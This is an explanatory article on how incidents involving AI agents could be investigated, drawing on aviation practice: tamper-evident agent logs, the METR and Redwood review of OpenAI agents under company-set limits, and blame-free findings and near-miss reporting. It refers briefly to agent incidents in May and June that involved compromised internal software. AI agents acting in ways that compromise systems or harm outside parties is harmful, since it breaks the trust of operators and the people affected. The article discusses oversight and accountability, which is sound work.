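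Many companies keep traces of their AI agents, which serve as a kind of flight recorder, and *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes a format with tamper-evident logs. These records mostly lack protection from the operator, who usually decides what to record, how long to keep it and what an investigator sees. Even anchoring the logs externally would not make the operator hand them over.

The investigation was partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI beyond the free computing credits, and they published conclusions that differ from the company's. But OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions with them, and could remove any non-public information. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging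 companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

METR has proposed more thorough independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned repairs address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Critics of the arrangement at OpenAI want outside investigators to have access like the NTSB's, control over their own reports, and a legal right to be admitted after serious incidents, which would free them from worrying about being invited back.

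An investigation can trace responsibility along the chain of delegation and still reach findings without blame if it is kept apart from lawsuits and discipline, as it is in aviation. US courts, for example, may not use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a claim for damages. The refund shop could similarly promise not to punish the employee for an honest account of the second payment. If it disciplined her for relying on the agent's note, the next employee might not report a mistake. AI companies have no comparable general protection, and critics, competitors and lawyers can use a candid report against them.

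There has been more progress on sharing lessons. OpenAI published its report and told the developer of the compromised internal software about the flaws so that the developer could fix them. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline. But each company still decides how much to disclose beyond what the law requires. Aviation also collects confidential reports of near misses. In the United States, these go to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A similar system for agents could have used the events of May and June to warn other developers before any outside company was harmed.
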